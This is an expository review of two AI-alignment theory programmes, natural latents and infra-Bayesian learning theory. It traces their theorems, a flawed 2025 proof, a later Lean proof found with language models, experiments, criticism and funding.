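*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X and Y but may explain them with different latents. It assumes that Alice's latent Γ and Bob's latent V each fully explain the connection between X and Y. It proves that Alice can be sure Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a deterministic natural latent.

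One can prove the "if" part in two steps. Bob's uncertainty about Γ consists of what he would lose by learning X and what would remain afterwards, and the remainder is at most H(Γ|X):

H(Γ|V) ≤ I(Γ;X|V) + H(Γ|X)

After V, any information that Γ still shares with X must either be in Y as well, in which case it counts towards the mediation error, or be a part of Γ that Y does not reveal:

I(Γ;X|V) ≤ I(X;Y|V) + H(Γ|Y)

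Putting the two together gives

H(Γ|V) ≤ I(X;Y|V) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y)

If V explains nearly everything and each observation nearly determines Γ, then V nearly determines Γ. Wentworth and Lorell compare V to a pipe, because anything about Γ that is present at both ends must have passed through it. They prove the inequality with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a post by another reader, gives a shorter algebraic proof.

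For the "only if" part, Bob can use X itself as his latent, since X trivially explains its own connection with Y, and he can likewise use Y. If Alice's latent follows from every latent Bob might use, it follows from X alone and from Y alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Their numerical example uses the winning side in a run of throws, with the bias drawn uniformly and two runs of 1,000 throws, as in the table. Someone who sees the second run still has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first run's winner. The true figure is about 0.04, so the bound is reasonably tight here.

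The theorem applies only if Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into X and Y, and Bob has a latent that explains how X and Y are connected. The forecaster with the enormous table of correlations need not have such a latent. The theorem guarantees that he could calculate the temperature from either half of his thermometers, but not that any feature of his table represents temperature. This matters for neural networks, because no one knows in advance which internal variables, if any, explain a given connection between X and Y.

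### The conjecture and the first proof

Wentworth's earlier paper, also called *Natural Latents*, used the stochastic definition, which gave a weaker guarantee. Bob's latent had to contain everything that Alice's revealed about the observations, but it did not have to determine Alice's latent. Wentworth and Lorell preferred the deterministic definition but feared that it applied to fewer situations. They would lose nothing by adopting it if a deterministic natural latent of similar quality existed whenever a stochastic one did.

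That is easy to prove when the errors are exactly zero. The possible values of X and Y then fall into separate blocks, and within each block X and Y are independent. The block's label is a deterministic natural latent, and any stochastic natural latent is this label plus noise. With small errors, the blocks are no longer fully separate, so the argument fails.

On 21 April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case. They wanted it to show that if a stochastic latent has errors of at most ε, there is a deterministic latent with errors of perhaps 2ε or 3ε. In May they announced a second prize problem, with two awards of $500. The first problem attracted several serious attempts. One person reduced it to two tosses of a coin whose bias is either k or 1 − k. The best deterministic latent for this coin switches abruptly from the bias to a constant as k approaches one half, and none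 of the constructions this person tried switched in the right place. This person concluded that they probably lacked the right skills. Another outlined an approach but left it for others because finishing it would have taken too much work.

On 22 August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell closed the bounty with their own proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They had spent most of the intervening four months on the proof, which gave a constant of 9.

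The proof begins by replacing the latent V with a resampled version, drawn using the probabilities that X alone implies for V. The new latent depends only on X, so one of the redundancy errors drops to zero, and Wentworth and Lorell use an earlier theorem of theirs to show that the other errors grow only moderately. They then consider a latent that is at least as good as this one and cannot be improved on one error without getting worse on another. Overlapping values of such a latent make identical predictions, so they can be merged without increasing any error, and the merged latent is deterministic.

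They expected the result to be the basis for almost all of their later work on natural latents. One reader had been disappointed by the programme's recent publications, which seemed to strengthen the foundations without advancing the core ideas, but called the proof a real step forward.

### The error

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty as a project at Dovetail, Altair's research group. Wentworth and Lorell published first, so Harwood and Gillen decided to study the proof and improve its constant. After about 20 hours they found that the resampling step was wrong.

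The earlier theorem behind this step compared two probability distributions with a simplified formula that is accurate when they are nearly equal. The proof shrank most of the probabilities in both distributions to bring them close together. This reduces the difference between two probabilities, but the formula's accuracy depends on their ratio, which can stay the same. If one distribution gives an event probability 2z and the other gives it z, the first is twice the second however small z becomes.

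Harwood and Gillen also found a distribution for which resampling increased the error more than tenfold. With Lorell's help, they strengthened the example until the increase had no upper limit, so a larger constant could not fix the step. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical tests and attributed them to rounding errors. One of the two who found the example suspected the same at first and spent a full day looking for a fault in his code. The suspicion was reasonable because the examples involve probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹⁰, and it took arbitrary-precision software to rule out rounding errors.

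Soon afterwards, Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. That was too pessimistic. The translation paper, which came out two weeks after the false proof, does not use resampling. Its theorem assumes a deterministic latent from the start, and the two inequalities above need no other assumption. But the paper did lose its justification for assuming a deterministic latent. When Wentworth and Lorell introduced the paper on the forum, they said they could now use the cleaner definition without losing generality, and they had to withdraw this remark.

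In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) reported several months of part-time work on a replacement proof. They almost proved the conjecture for X and Y that each have two equally likely values. They lacked only a proof that the best stochastic latent they had found was the best overall. For such X and Y, the best deterministic latent has at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. Long computer searches over other pairs with two or three values each found no higher ratio.

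Part of their approach starts from a bound that Harwood had derived in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*. A constant latent has a total error of I(X;Y), and a copy of one observation has an error of H(Y|X) or H(X|Y), so the best deterministic latent has an error no larger than the smallest of these three quantities. If every stochastic latent had an error of at least some fixed fraction of that minimum, the conjecture would follow.

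A reader showed that this cannot work in general. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits that agree on the first k and are otherwise independent. The shared half is a natural latent with no error, yet all three quantities equal k. Harwood and Gillen ended without a good lead, though they guessed that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

### The proof by machine

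It took seven months. On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a proof written in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program verifies every step. He had spent about a month trying different ways to make leading language models formalise the problem and search for a proof. The theorem covers any X and Y with finitely many values. There is a single constant C such that for every latent V there is a deterministic Γ with

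I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)]

Lorell's proof gives C = 1771. He published no version in ordinary prose and could not explain why the problem was so difficult. He hoped a simpler proof would make the reason clear.

Lean rules out a mistaken step, but the models could still have proved something slightly different from the conjecture. There is good evidence that they did not. Before Lorell's announcement, a participant had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture by hand. The proof also establishes that version, with a little extra code to connect the two, and it passed a stricter checker designed to catch attempts at cheating. This participant therefore did not have to trust any AI output. Another reader checked Lorell's definitions and found them correct. Lorell's theorem is much better checked than the 2025 proof was when it was announced.

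Others soon lowered the constant. Anthropic's Claude Fable reduced it to 698, and the lowest figure in the discussion of the proof is 96. Another participant, working mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, produced a Lean proof for any number of observations, with a bound that depends on that number.

The best possible constant lies between 1.948 and 96. Lorell's numerical tests had kept giving about 1.838, but a participant has since raised the lower bound to 1.948. The earlier searches must have missed the worst cases, perhaps because these need variables with more than three values.

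That gap matters in practice. In the coin example, the exact bias has a total error of 1 bit, so Lorell's first theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 1771 bits, but a constant latent has an error of only 3.9 bits. Even C = 96 is useless here, although simple rounding gets within a factor of 1.25. At present the theorem is informative only when the stochastic errors are tiny compared with the information that X and Y share. It does guarantee that the deterministic errors fall to zero in proportion to the stochastic ones, which no one had been able to prove before.

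### A stronger version that fails

The theorem adds the three errors together, so a deterministic latent may do much worse on one of them if it does better on another. One participant wanted a stronger theorem, in which Γ explains the connection between X and Y at least as well as V does and has redundancy errors at most a constant times those of V. Another reader posted a counterexample written by Claude Opus 5, which is correct and short enough to check by hand.

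Let X be a fair coin toss and let Y be a copy of X that is flipped with probability q. The latent V reveals X with probability λ and is otherwise blank, as determined by a separate random draw. Write h(q) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q, so that X and Y share 1 − h(q) bits. When V is blank, X and Y still share all of those bits, so the mediation error is (1 − λ)(1 − h(q)). When V reveals X, it removes the h(q) bits of uncertainty about X that remain once Y is known, so one redundancy error, I(V;X|Y), is λh(q). The other is zero, since Y adds nothing about V once X is known.

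If Γ must be a function of X and Y, it cannot be a constant, because a constant explains slightly less than V. It must therefore divide the four possible pairs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, into at least two groups. The pairs can be arranged in a ring in which neighbours differ in one variable, and dividing the ring into groups takes at least two cuts. Each cut separates two pairs that have the same value for one variable. Someone who sees only that variable cannot tell the pairs apart, so each cut adds h(q)/2 to the redundancy errors. The errors therefore total at least h(q), and Γ = X achieves exactly that.

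The qualifying deterministic latent with the smallest redundancy error thus has 1/λ times the redundancy error of V, and this ratio grows without bound as λ approaches zero. With q = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, V has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and a redundancy error of 0.005, while any Γ that qualifies has a redundancy error of at least 0.469, a hundred times as much. The example is consistent with Lorell's theorem, because the errors of V add up to 0.530 bits, compared with 0.531 for a constant latent and only 0.469 for a copy of X.

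The stronger version fails because V can mix two strategies at random, revealing X one time in a hundred, and a deterministic latent cannot. Allowing Γ up to twice V's mediation error removes the problem, since a constant then qualifies whenever λ is at most one half, and for larger λ copying X gives at most twice V's error. The participant who had proposed the stronger version accepted the counterexample and turned to a weaker version that may still be true.

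### Criticism of the programme

In July 2022 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, reviewed many plans for making AI safe, including Wentworth's work. He complained that most plans don't address the hardest part, which is that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations far better than its good behaviour does. A translation theorem does not solve this on its own, since knowing which part of a machine stands for "human welfare" does not make the machine pursue it. A month later Wentworth suggested how finding the concept might help. If a system contains a general search process that takes a goal as its input, people could make the concept they found that goal. But no theorem about latents can establish that a system has such a process.

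Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of the natural abstractions programme in March 2023. They wrote out several of Wentworth's proofs in full and found that the theorems did not support some of his main claims, partly because the theorems did not handle approximation. They also criticised the programme's lack of precision, small number of experiments and limited use of existing research.

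Wentworth and Lorell have since dealt with part of this. Approximation is built into natural latents, and the translation theorem is precise and easy to check. But the false proof of 2025 supports the complaint about rigour, especially since its authors had seen warning signs in their own data. The lack of experiments is also still a fair criticism. The translation paper's only worked numerical example is the coin, and it discusses a gas, a die and a slowly changing random process only informally. It relies on other people's research for evidence that different neural networks develop similar concepts. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell pointed out that stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to look for in datasets, which would be a good place to start.

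It is also unclear how much the conjecture matters. Its authors described it in 2025 as a serious bottleneck. But after spending a great deal of AI computation on the problem, the participant who proposed the stronger version did not think it especially important to the wider natural abstractions agenda compared with many other questions. Both views could be sincere, since a missing lemma can hold up the people who want to use it without being central to anything else. The translation theorem had already been proved without the conjecture, which favours the participant's view.

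So far, most people who use natural latents belong to the same small community. Outsiders have proved the main theorem again, found the error, written the conjecture in Lean and compared the idea with condensation, Sam Eisenstat's related theory of concepts. This is more engagement than many forum posts get, but there is no sign yet of the wider use in statistics that would suggest a generally useful tool.

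### Which input closed the problem

Wentworth and Lorell have done most of the work. Their 2025 paper thanks the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, without giving amounts. The *Shallow review* of 2025 listed no funders for this agenda. Both funds and Wentworth's research predate 2022, so there is no obvious date when a large amount of new money arrived. The programme is therefore a poor test of whether more money speeds up results, though it still shows what a small amount of paid time can do.

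The effort spent on this one conjecture is easier to estimate. Wentworth and Lorell worked on it for up to eight researcher-months in 2025, and Lorell for about another month in 2026. With Harwood and Gillen's part-time work, the total is perhaps one researcher-year. Assuming a researcher-year costs $150,000, the salaries came to roughly that much. The cost of the AI models is unknown, but at least one person who attempted the proof was using what remained of a subscription's weekly allowance.

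The $500 prize attracted attempts but no solution. It may have been indirectly useful, because it led Harwood and Gillen to the problem and so to the error. ARIA paid for Harwood's share of the work reported in January 2026, so new public money contributed to the partial results.

Grants paid for the definitions, the precise statement of the conjecture and the failed proof. They presumably also paid for the month in which Lorell learned how to get a proof from the models. But one month with the 2026 models produced a proof after eight months of expert labour in 2025 had failed to. The 2025 models had not been good enough either. A participant who gave a partial argument to Google's Gemini that year got no proof, and after the error was found, a language model helped Wentworth and Lorell with only one lemma. Most plausibly, better AI solved the problem, with a paid specialist directing it.

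The specialist's contribution made some difference. Another researcher spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable in the background to prove the same result. The model kept finding flaws in its argument and repairing them, and after another week of trying to formalise it the researcher gave up, unsure how much of it was correct. Still, at least two other people were attempting the proof with AI at about the same time as Lorell, and the constant fell from 1771 to 96 after others joined. Someone would probably have proved the theorem within a few months even if Lorell had not been paid to work on it. For the underinvestment explanation, this is evidence that more labour can settle a well-posed conjecture quickly, but the extra labour came mostly from AI models that no funder of agency theory had paid to develop.

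## Infra-Bayesian learning theory: what a small funded group has proved

The machine that alternates heads and tails misleads a Bayesian agent because no hypothesis on the agent's list is true. Learning theorists call such an environment non-realizable. Infra-Bayesianism replaces complete hypotheses with partial ones, which can be true even when the agent cannot describe the whole world. This programme is a better test of the underinvestment explanation than natural latents, because ARIA gave it new public money and named two subjects the work should cover.

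### How a false list does its damage

When every hypothesis is false, Bayes' rule still shifts belief towards the one that gives the data the highest probability. This is sensible, but that hypothesis may be useless for the decision at hand.

Suppose an agent earns a dollar for each bit it guesses correctly. The bits come in pairs, and the second always copies the first. The first bits come from a source the agent can't model and happen to be 1 half the time. The agent starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses. Hypothesis A contains the copying rule but also gives each first bit a 95% chance of being 1. Hypothesis B treats every bit as a fair coin toss. A gives probability 0.95 to a pair of ones and 0.05 to a pair of zeros, a geometric average of about 0.22, while B gives every pair 0.25. After 100 pairs, the agent's probability for A is about one in a million. Because A combined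 the copying rule with a bad guess about the first bits, the agent has discarded a rule that never failed. It now guesses at random and earns a dollar per pair on average.

Adding a hypothesis that combines the copying rule with fair coin tosses would fix only this example. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) presents the lack of a true hypothesis as the main reason for developing infra-Bayesianism.

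Other agents make the problem worse. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. The strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to it. If Alice uses that strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false. Finding a general class that contains its own learners is known as the grain of truth problem, which *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes as still open.

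### Sets of probabilities

A credal set is a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. For a single yes-or-no event, a credal set is a range of probabilities.

Suppose an agent can choose between 40 cents and a ticket that pays a dollar if the next ball drawn from an urn is red. The agent knows only that the chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.6, so the ticket's expected value is between 30 and 60 cents. An infra-Bayesian agent picks the option with the highest worst-case expected value, so it takes the 40 cents. A Bayesian agent that considers every chance in the range equally likely values the ticket at 45 cents and takes the ticket.

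A ticket that pays if the ball is not red is worth at least 40 cents, so the infra-Bayesian is indifferent between it and the sure payment. The worst case for this ticket is a 0.6 chance of red, whereas for the first ticket it was 0.3. No single probability of red gives both values. The agent can do better by tossing a fair coin to choose between the tickets, which is worth 50 cents whatever the chance of red.

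For the pairs of bits, an infra-Bayesian can use the hypothesis that the second bit copies the first, without assuming anything about the first. If it guesses each first bit at random and then predicts that the second will match the actual first bit, it is guaranteed an average of $1.50 per pair, 50% more than the Bayesian earned.

By 2020, philosophers and statisticians had worked with sets of probabilities for decades, and the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had derived the worst-case rule from axioms about preferences in 1989. Kosoy and Alexander Appel mainly added a theory of how such an agent should update and learn.

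An agent that updates each distribution separately can reverse an earlier preference whatever it learns. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias, and tells the agent only whether they match. Beforehand, a ticket that pays a dollar if the fair coin lands heads is worth 50 cents, so the agent prefers it to a sure 45 cents. Then the agent hears that the coins match. If the second coin always lands heads, the fair coin must have landed heads, and if the second always lands tails, the fair coin must have landed tails. The agent now thinks the chance that the fair coin landed heads could be anything from 0 to 1, so it gives up the ticket for the 45 cents. It would do the same if it heard that the coins differ.

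Kosoy and Appel's rule avoids this by attaching a weight and an offset to each distribution. The offset records what the agent would have earned had the report been different. The ticket pays only after a match if the second coin always lands heads, and only after a mismatch if it always lands tails. When the agent counts both branches, keeping the ticket is worth 50 cents in either case. Giving it up only after a match could be worth as little as 22.5 cents, so the agent sticks to its plan.

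### Regret

Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best policy it could have followed. For infra-Bayesian agents, that policy is the one with the best guarantee under the true hypothesis. If V* is the highest worst-case reward per round that the true hypothesis allows, the regret over T rounds is

R = T × V* − (expected total reward)

In the choice between the red ticket and the sure payment, V* is 40 cents. An agent that takes the ticket 1,000 times earns $300 if the chance of red stays at 0.3, so its regret is $100. If the chance is 0.6, it earns $600 and its regret is −$200. A learner does not know the true hypothesis at the start, so some regret is unavoidable. Theorists want regret to grow more slowly than T, because the average regret per round then shrinks towards zero. If regret grows like √T, the average after 10,000 rounds is a hundredth of what it was after one round.

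If the first bits in the earlier example were all 1 and no hypothesis described this pattern, an agent could miss it forever and still have no regret under this standard. But when several partial hypotheses are true at once, the agent must do about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees.

### Agents that face a predictor

In Newcomb's problem, an open box contains $1, and a closed box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whatever is in the closed box, taking both brings $1 more than taking only the closed one, but agents who take only the closed box end up richer if the predictor is accurate.

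In 2020 Kosoy and Appel described how to express this as a worst case. The credal set contains a world where the closed box is full and one where it is empty. In either world, the agent receives an enormous imaginary reward if it proves the prediction wrong, so the worst case is always one where the predictor was right. The worst case is $10 for taking one box and $1 for taking both, so the agent takes one.

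*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of posts that opens with Gelb's essay, extends this approach to agents who face such a problem repeatedly, and covers several variants on which the two standard decision theories fail. The guarantee requires pseudocausality, which roughly means that what happens to the agent must not depend on what it would do in situations its own policy makes impossible.

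### From forum posts to a public grant

Kosoy and Appel published the framework on the AI Alignment Forum in August and September 2020. When Kosoy explained it in March 2021 on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, its stated purposes were to handle worlds outside the agent's hypotheses and worlds that simulate the agent. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a version for agents that do not assume a boundary between themselves and the world, followed in late 2021. In April 2023 Kosoy published a long status report on her wider learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents and then provably safe designs.

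Her research group is now called the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, or CORAL. Two bodies with the acronym ALTER have supported it. One is a nonprofit, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience. The other, the ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project, raises money for researchers working on the agenda.

The nonprofit received the ARIA grant under TA1.1, the theory part of the Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for the theory teams lists Kosoy as project lead, with David Manheim, Appel and Gergely Szucs. On that page, the team promises mathematically rigorous theories of subjects including "ambiguous online learning" and "infra-bayesian regret bounds". These are topics rather than particular theorems, so almost any serious paper on each would fulfil the promise. ARIA also wanted its theory teams to jointly define formal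 languages for describing the world and stating safety requirements, which is very different from proving regret bounds.

### Regret bounds for partial hypotheses

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) contains the main result on the second topic. In each round, an agent chooses an action, observes an outcome and calculates a reward between 0 and 1. A model assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to each action. An opponent can pick any distribution that the true model allows, and can change its choice each round in response to everything the agent has done. One example is a household robot that can predict its own movements fairly well but can only narrow down what people might do.

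Their starting point is the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how hard it is to learn to act well. Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, refined it for ordinary models, which give a single distribution per action. Suppose the learner's current estimate of the world is M̄, and it draws its next action from a distribution p. The coefficient is

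dec(ε) = min over p of max over M of [V(M) − average reward of p under M],

where M ranges over models that satisfy

average over p of D²(M̄, M) ≤ ε².

V(M) is the best expected reward available under M. D is the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily data can distinguish two distributions. The learner picks p, and then an opponent picks the model on which p performs worst, choosing only among models that data gathered under p would hardly distinguish from the current estimate. If the coefficient is small, the learner can always find a way of acting that either earns nearly the maximum or shows that its estimate is wrong.

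Appel and Kosoy make three changes. First, they use a one-way distance. A forecast of 0.5 for red is at distance zero from the range 0.3 to 0.6, because the range allows it, but the range is not at distance zero from the forecast. Second, they calculate the learner's reward under its estimate M̄, because the worst-case reward under M may be far lower than what the opponent delivers. Third, they soften the cut-off, so that a model whose squared distance is twice the limit still keeps half its weight. They needed the softer cut-off because the earlier algorithm gave no guarantee for models beyond the limit.

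The learner also has to make forecasts, which it does with a method that works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor with some initial wealth. If a model is true, its bettor profits on average when the market's forecasts fall outside that model's credal set. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. No bettor can own more than that total, so the forecasts cannot keep straying from a true model. With 1,000 models, the total squared error stays below about 12 with 99% probability, however many rounds the agent plays.

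Forecasts can be accurate in this sense and still be too optimistic. Suppose an action's reward is at least 0.7 under the true model, its actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecasts are consistent with the model, but the agent keeps expecting too much. Adding a pessimistic bettor that profits from such overestimates keeps their total to roughly √T.

This method borrows the idea of a betting market from logical induction, often called Garrabrant induction. Kosoy found it encouraging that two theories that grew out of thinking about uncertainty in mathematics could work together in this way. The connection is real but limited, because Appel and Kosoy borrowed the idea deliberately and did not prove that either theory implies the other.

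The bounds are loose. The table shows how the best achievable regret depends on how fast the new coefficient shrinks, omitting the forecasting term and logarithmic factors.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Regret is at most about | Regret is at least about |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | no bound from this theorem |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

For a million rounds, the middle row gives a regret between roughly 1,000 and 32,000, whereas the upper and lower bounds nearly meet for ordinary models. The new bounds still determine which problems an agent can learn at all, meaning that its regret grows like T raised to some power below 1. If forecasting is feasible, these are exactly the problems whose coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε.

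Appel and Kosoy applied the theory to two cases, one of which is the robust linear bandit. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and sees only the result of the arm it chose. Kosoy (2024) had already proved in her master's thesis at the Hebrew University, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, that regret for this case grows like √T with a factor of Z², where Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses. The new bound has a factor of Z instead, so it is 100 times smaller when Z is 100.

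The other case is reinforcement learning in repeated episodes with S states and A actions. Over T episodes, the new bound grows like √T, whereas the best earlier one grew like T^(2/3), but the new bound grows faster with the number of states. After adjusting for a difference in how the two papers scale rewards, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds about S⁷ × A. With ten states and two actions, that is about 20 million episodes. The older bound is still better for most practical purposes, although the new one shows that √T growth is possible in principle.

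The paper appeared at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, a leading venue in the field, so referees from outside the alignment community have assessed it. Its acknowledgements list ARIA, MIRI, the Effective Ventures Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation.

### Predictions with more than one right answer

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, June 2025) corresponds to the other promised topic. In this paper, a hypothesis gives a set of admissible labels for each case, and the learner also answers with a set. For example, in a Python program that starts with "2=", the next character must be another equals sign, but after "2==" it could be a digit or the first character of a variable name. The learner's answer is correct if it contains the label that actually follows and nothing that the true hypothesis forbids. An answer is overconfident if it leaves out the actual label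 and underconfident if it includes forbidden labels, though the learner may never find out that it included them.

In the standard theory, where each case has a single right label, the number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proved that ambiguous learning adds exactly one possibility between these, which is growth like √N up to logarithmic factors. Ambiguous learning can also be much harder. With 1,000 hypotheses, a standard learner need never make more than nine mistakes, but Kosoy gives a class of the same size on which an opponent can force 999 mistakes from any deterministic learner in the ambiguous setting.

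These hypotheses contain no probabilities, which makes the theory much simpler than full infra-Bayesianism. The theory also assumes that one of them is true of the data, although that hypothesis can leave much about the data unspecified. The result is a complete classification of a new problem, and it fits ARIA's promise well.

### Making the learner fast enough to run

Regret bounds are of little use if choosing an action takes too long, and neither the thesis nor the 2025 conference paper gave a fast algorithm. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak found one for a special case of the robust linear bandit, where the set of arms and the set of outcomes are both balls and the unknown constraints on average outcomes are linear.

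Their first algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that represents what it has learned about the constraints. It picks the arm with the best worst-case reward among the outcomes the ellipsoid allows, plays that arm for a fixed number of rounds, and enlarges the ellipsoid if the average outcome falls outside it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so only a few are possible. Regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3). An improved version penalises outcomes outside the ellipsoid instead of excluding them, and abandons an arm as soon as the evidence is strong enough. This reduces the regret to about √T, or roughly 1,000 instead of 10,000 for a million rounds. No learner can beat √T by more than logarithmic factors.

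Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, which means that almost certainly no algorithm solves every instance quickly. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. This is a serious restriction, because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. Learning can be hard even when someone who knew the true hypothesis could easily find the best arm.

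According to the paper, Kosoy and Pathak proved the hardness results and the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then used their notes to improve the bound to √T.

### A test by outsiders

In May 2026 people outside CORAL published *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), which presents what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent. Fourteen participants in SPAR, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors in AI safety, wrote the paper with their mentor, Paul Rapoport. A workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted it.

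They first tested their agent with a credal set containing a single distribution, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four bandit problems. Then they gave it two arms whose chances of paying could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of paying. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of chances, so some chose the first arm. This is a weak baseline because, as the paper acknowledges, a Bayesian agent that considered all combinations equally likely would also have chosen the second arm.

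In Newcomb's problem, with the payoffs of $10 and $1 used above, the agent took one box whenever the predictor was right more than 55% of the time, which is the optimal threshold. But the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative experiment uses two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm is also a trap that occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worse of the two possibilities.

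| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The table shows Bayesian agents that always take the action they currently consider best. Agents that explored by Thompson sampling, which picks actions according to how likely each is to be best, did about as badly with the wrong prior.

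The infra-Bayesian agent clearly avoids disaster when the Bayesian's prior is badly wrong, but it incurs a hundred times the Bayesian's median regret when the world is probably safe. Each pull of the trap loses 9.6 on average in a risky world, and each pull of the worse arm loses 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian who knows which arm gives the higher reward will therefore avoid that arm once the probability of a risky world exceeds 4%. So a Bayesian with a moderately cautious prior would have matched the infra-Bayesian agent without any new theory.

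Aryal and colleagues say that their agent handles only finite outcomes, small sets of hypotheses and problems in which actions have no lasting effects. Its regret still grows linearly with time. The experiments show that the framework can be implemented and behaves as intended. They do not test the 2025 regret bounds or a realistic case of non-realizability, where the infra-Bayesian agent would have to find useful partial hypotheses for itself.

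### Criticism

The theory is notoriously hard to read. Around 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research charity, awarded £9,600 for a three-month project to summarise it. David Matolcsi spent three and a half months studying it under Kosoy's mentorship and published a mostly critical review in February 2023. He advised newcomers who care about the same questions to try their own ideas first, because the technical foundations take months to learn and might not lead to answers.

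Matolcsi also doubts that the first dangerous AI systems will be coherent enough for an ideal theory to describe them, and he points out that real agents could only approximate infra-Bayesian ones, just as they can only approximate Bayesian ones. Kosoy guesses that powerful agents would tend towards this way of reasoning, and that understanding the ideal will help us understand the approximations. Neither has much evidence yet. The hardness results of 2026 somewhat strengthen Matolcsi's point about approximation, since an agent that has to act in reasonable time may have to depart a long way from the ideal.

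In another exchange on the forum, a critic observed that no one really knew when an infra-Bayesian agent can learn. The reply was that it should be able to learn if the world contains no traps, meaning irreversible mistakes. A world has no traps, for example, if time divides into episodes and nothing carries over between them. The 2025 theorems have since dealt with that case in detail. They don't cover an agent that can ruin everything on its first attempt, which is the situation that worries people most about AI.

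### Money, people and pace

In an undated request on the funding site Manifund, titled *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for about a year's salary and costs for a third CORAL researcher. The team then consisted of her and Appel. They had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, with money from ARIA, a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund lists the request as not funded, with nothing raised.

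ARIA's list of funded projects gives neither the size of Kosoy's grant nor its dates. If that year's $400,000 is the complete total, ARIA gave less than that, because four other sources also contributed. ARIA now marks the project and six of the other 21 theory projects as closed, but doesn't say whether closed projects ended on schedule. The October 2026 paper, which grew out of a few months of work with models released this year, still lists ARIA in its acknowledgements, along with Coefficient Giving. Its second author, Vinayak Pathak, gives CORAL as his affiliation, so the group seems to have found a third researcher despite the failed request.

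| Period | Main output | New support |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2023 | The framework, physicalism and a status report, mostly as forum posts | None from ARIA |
| May 2024 | First √T bound for robust linear bandits | ARIA's programme was only starting |
| April to June 2025 | General regret theory; ambiguous online learning | ARIA, with several private funders |
| March to September 2026 | Three papers on predicting sequences | Better AI models |
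| October 2026 | Fast learner for one class of bandits | ARIA, Coefficient Giving and GPT-6 Astra |

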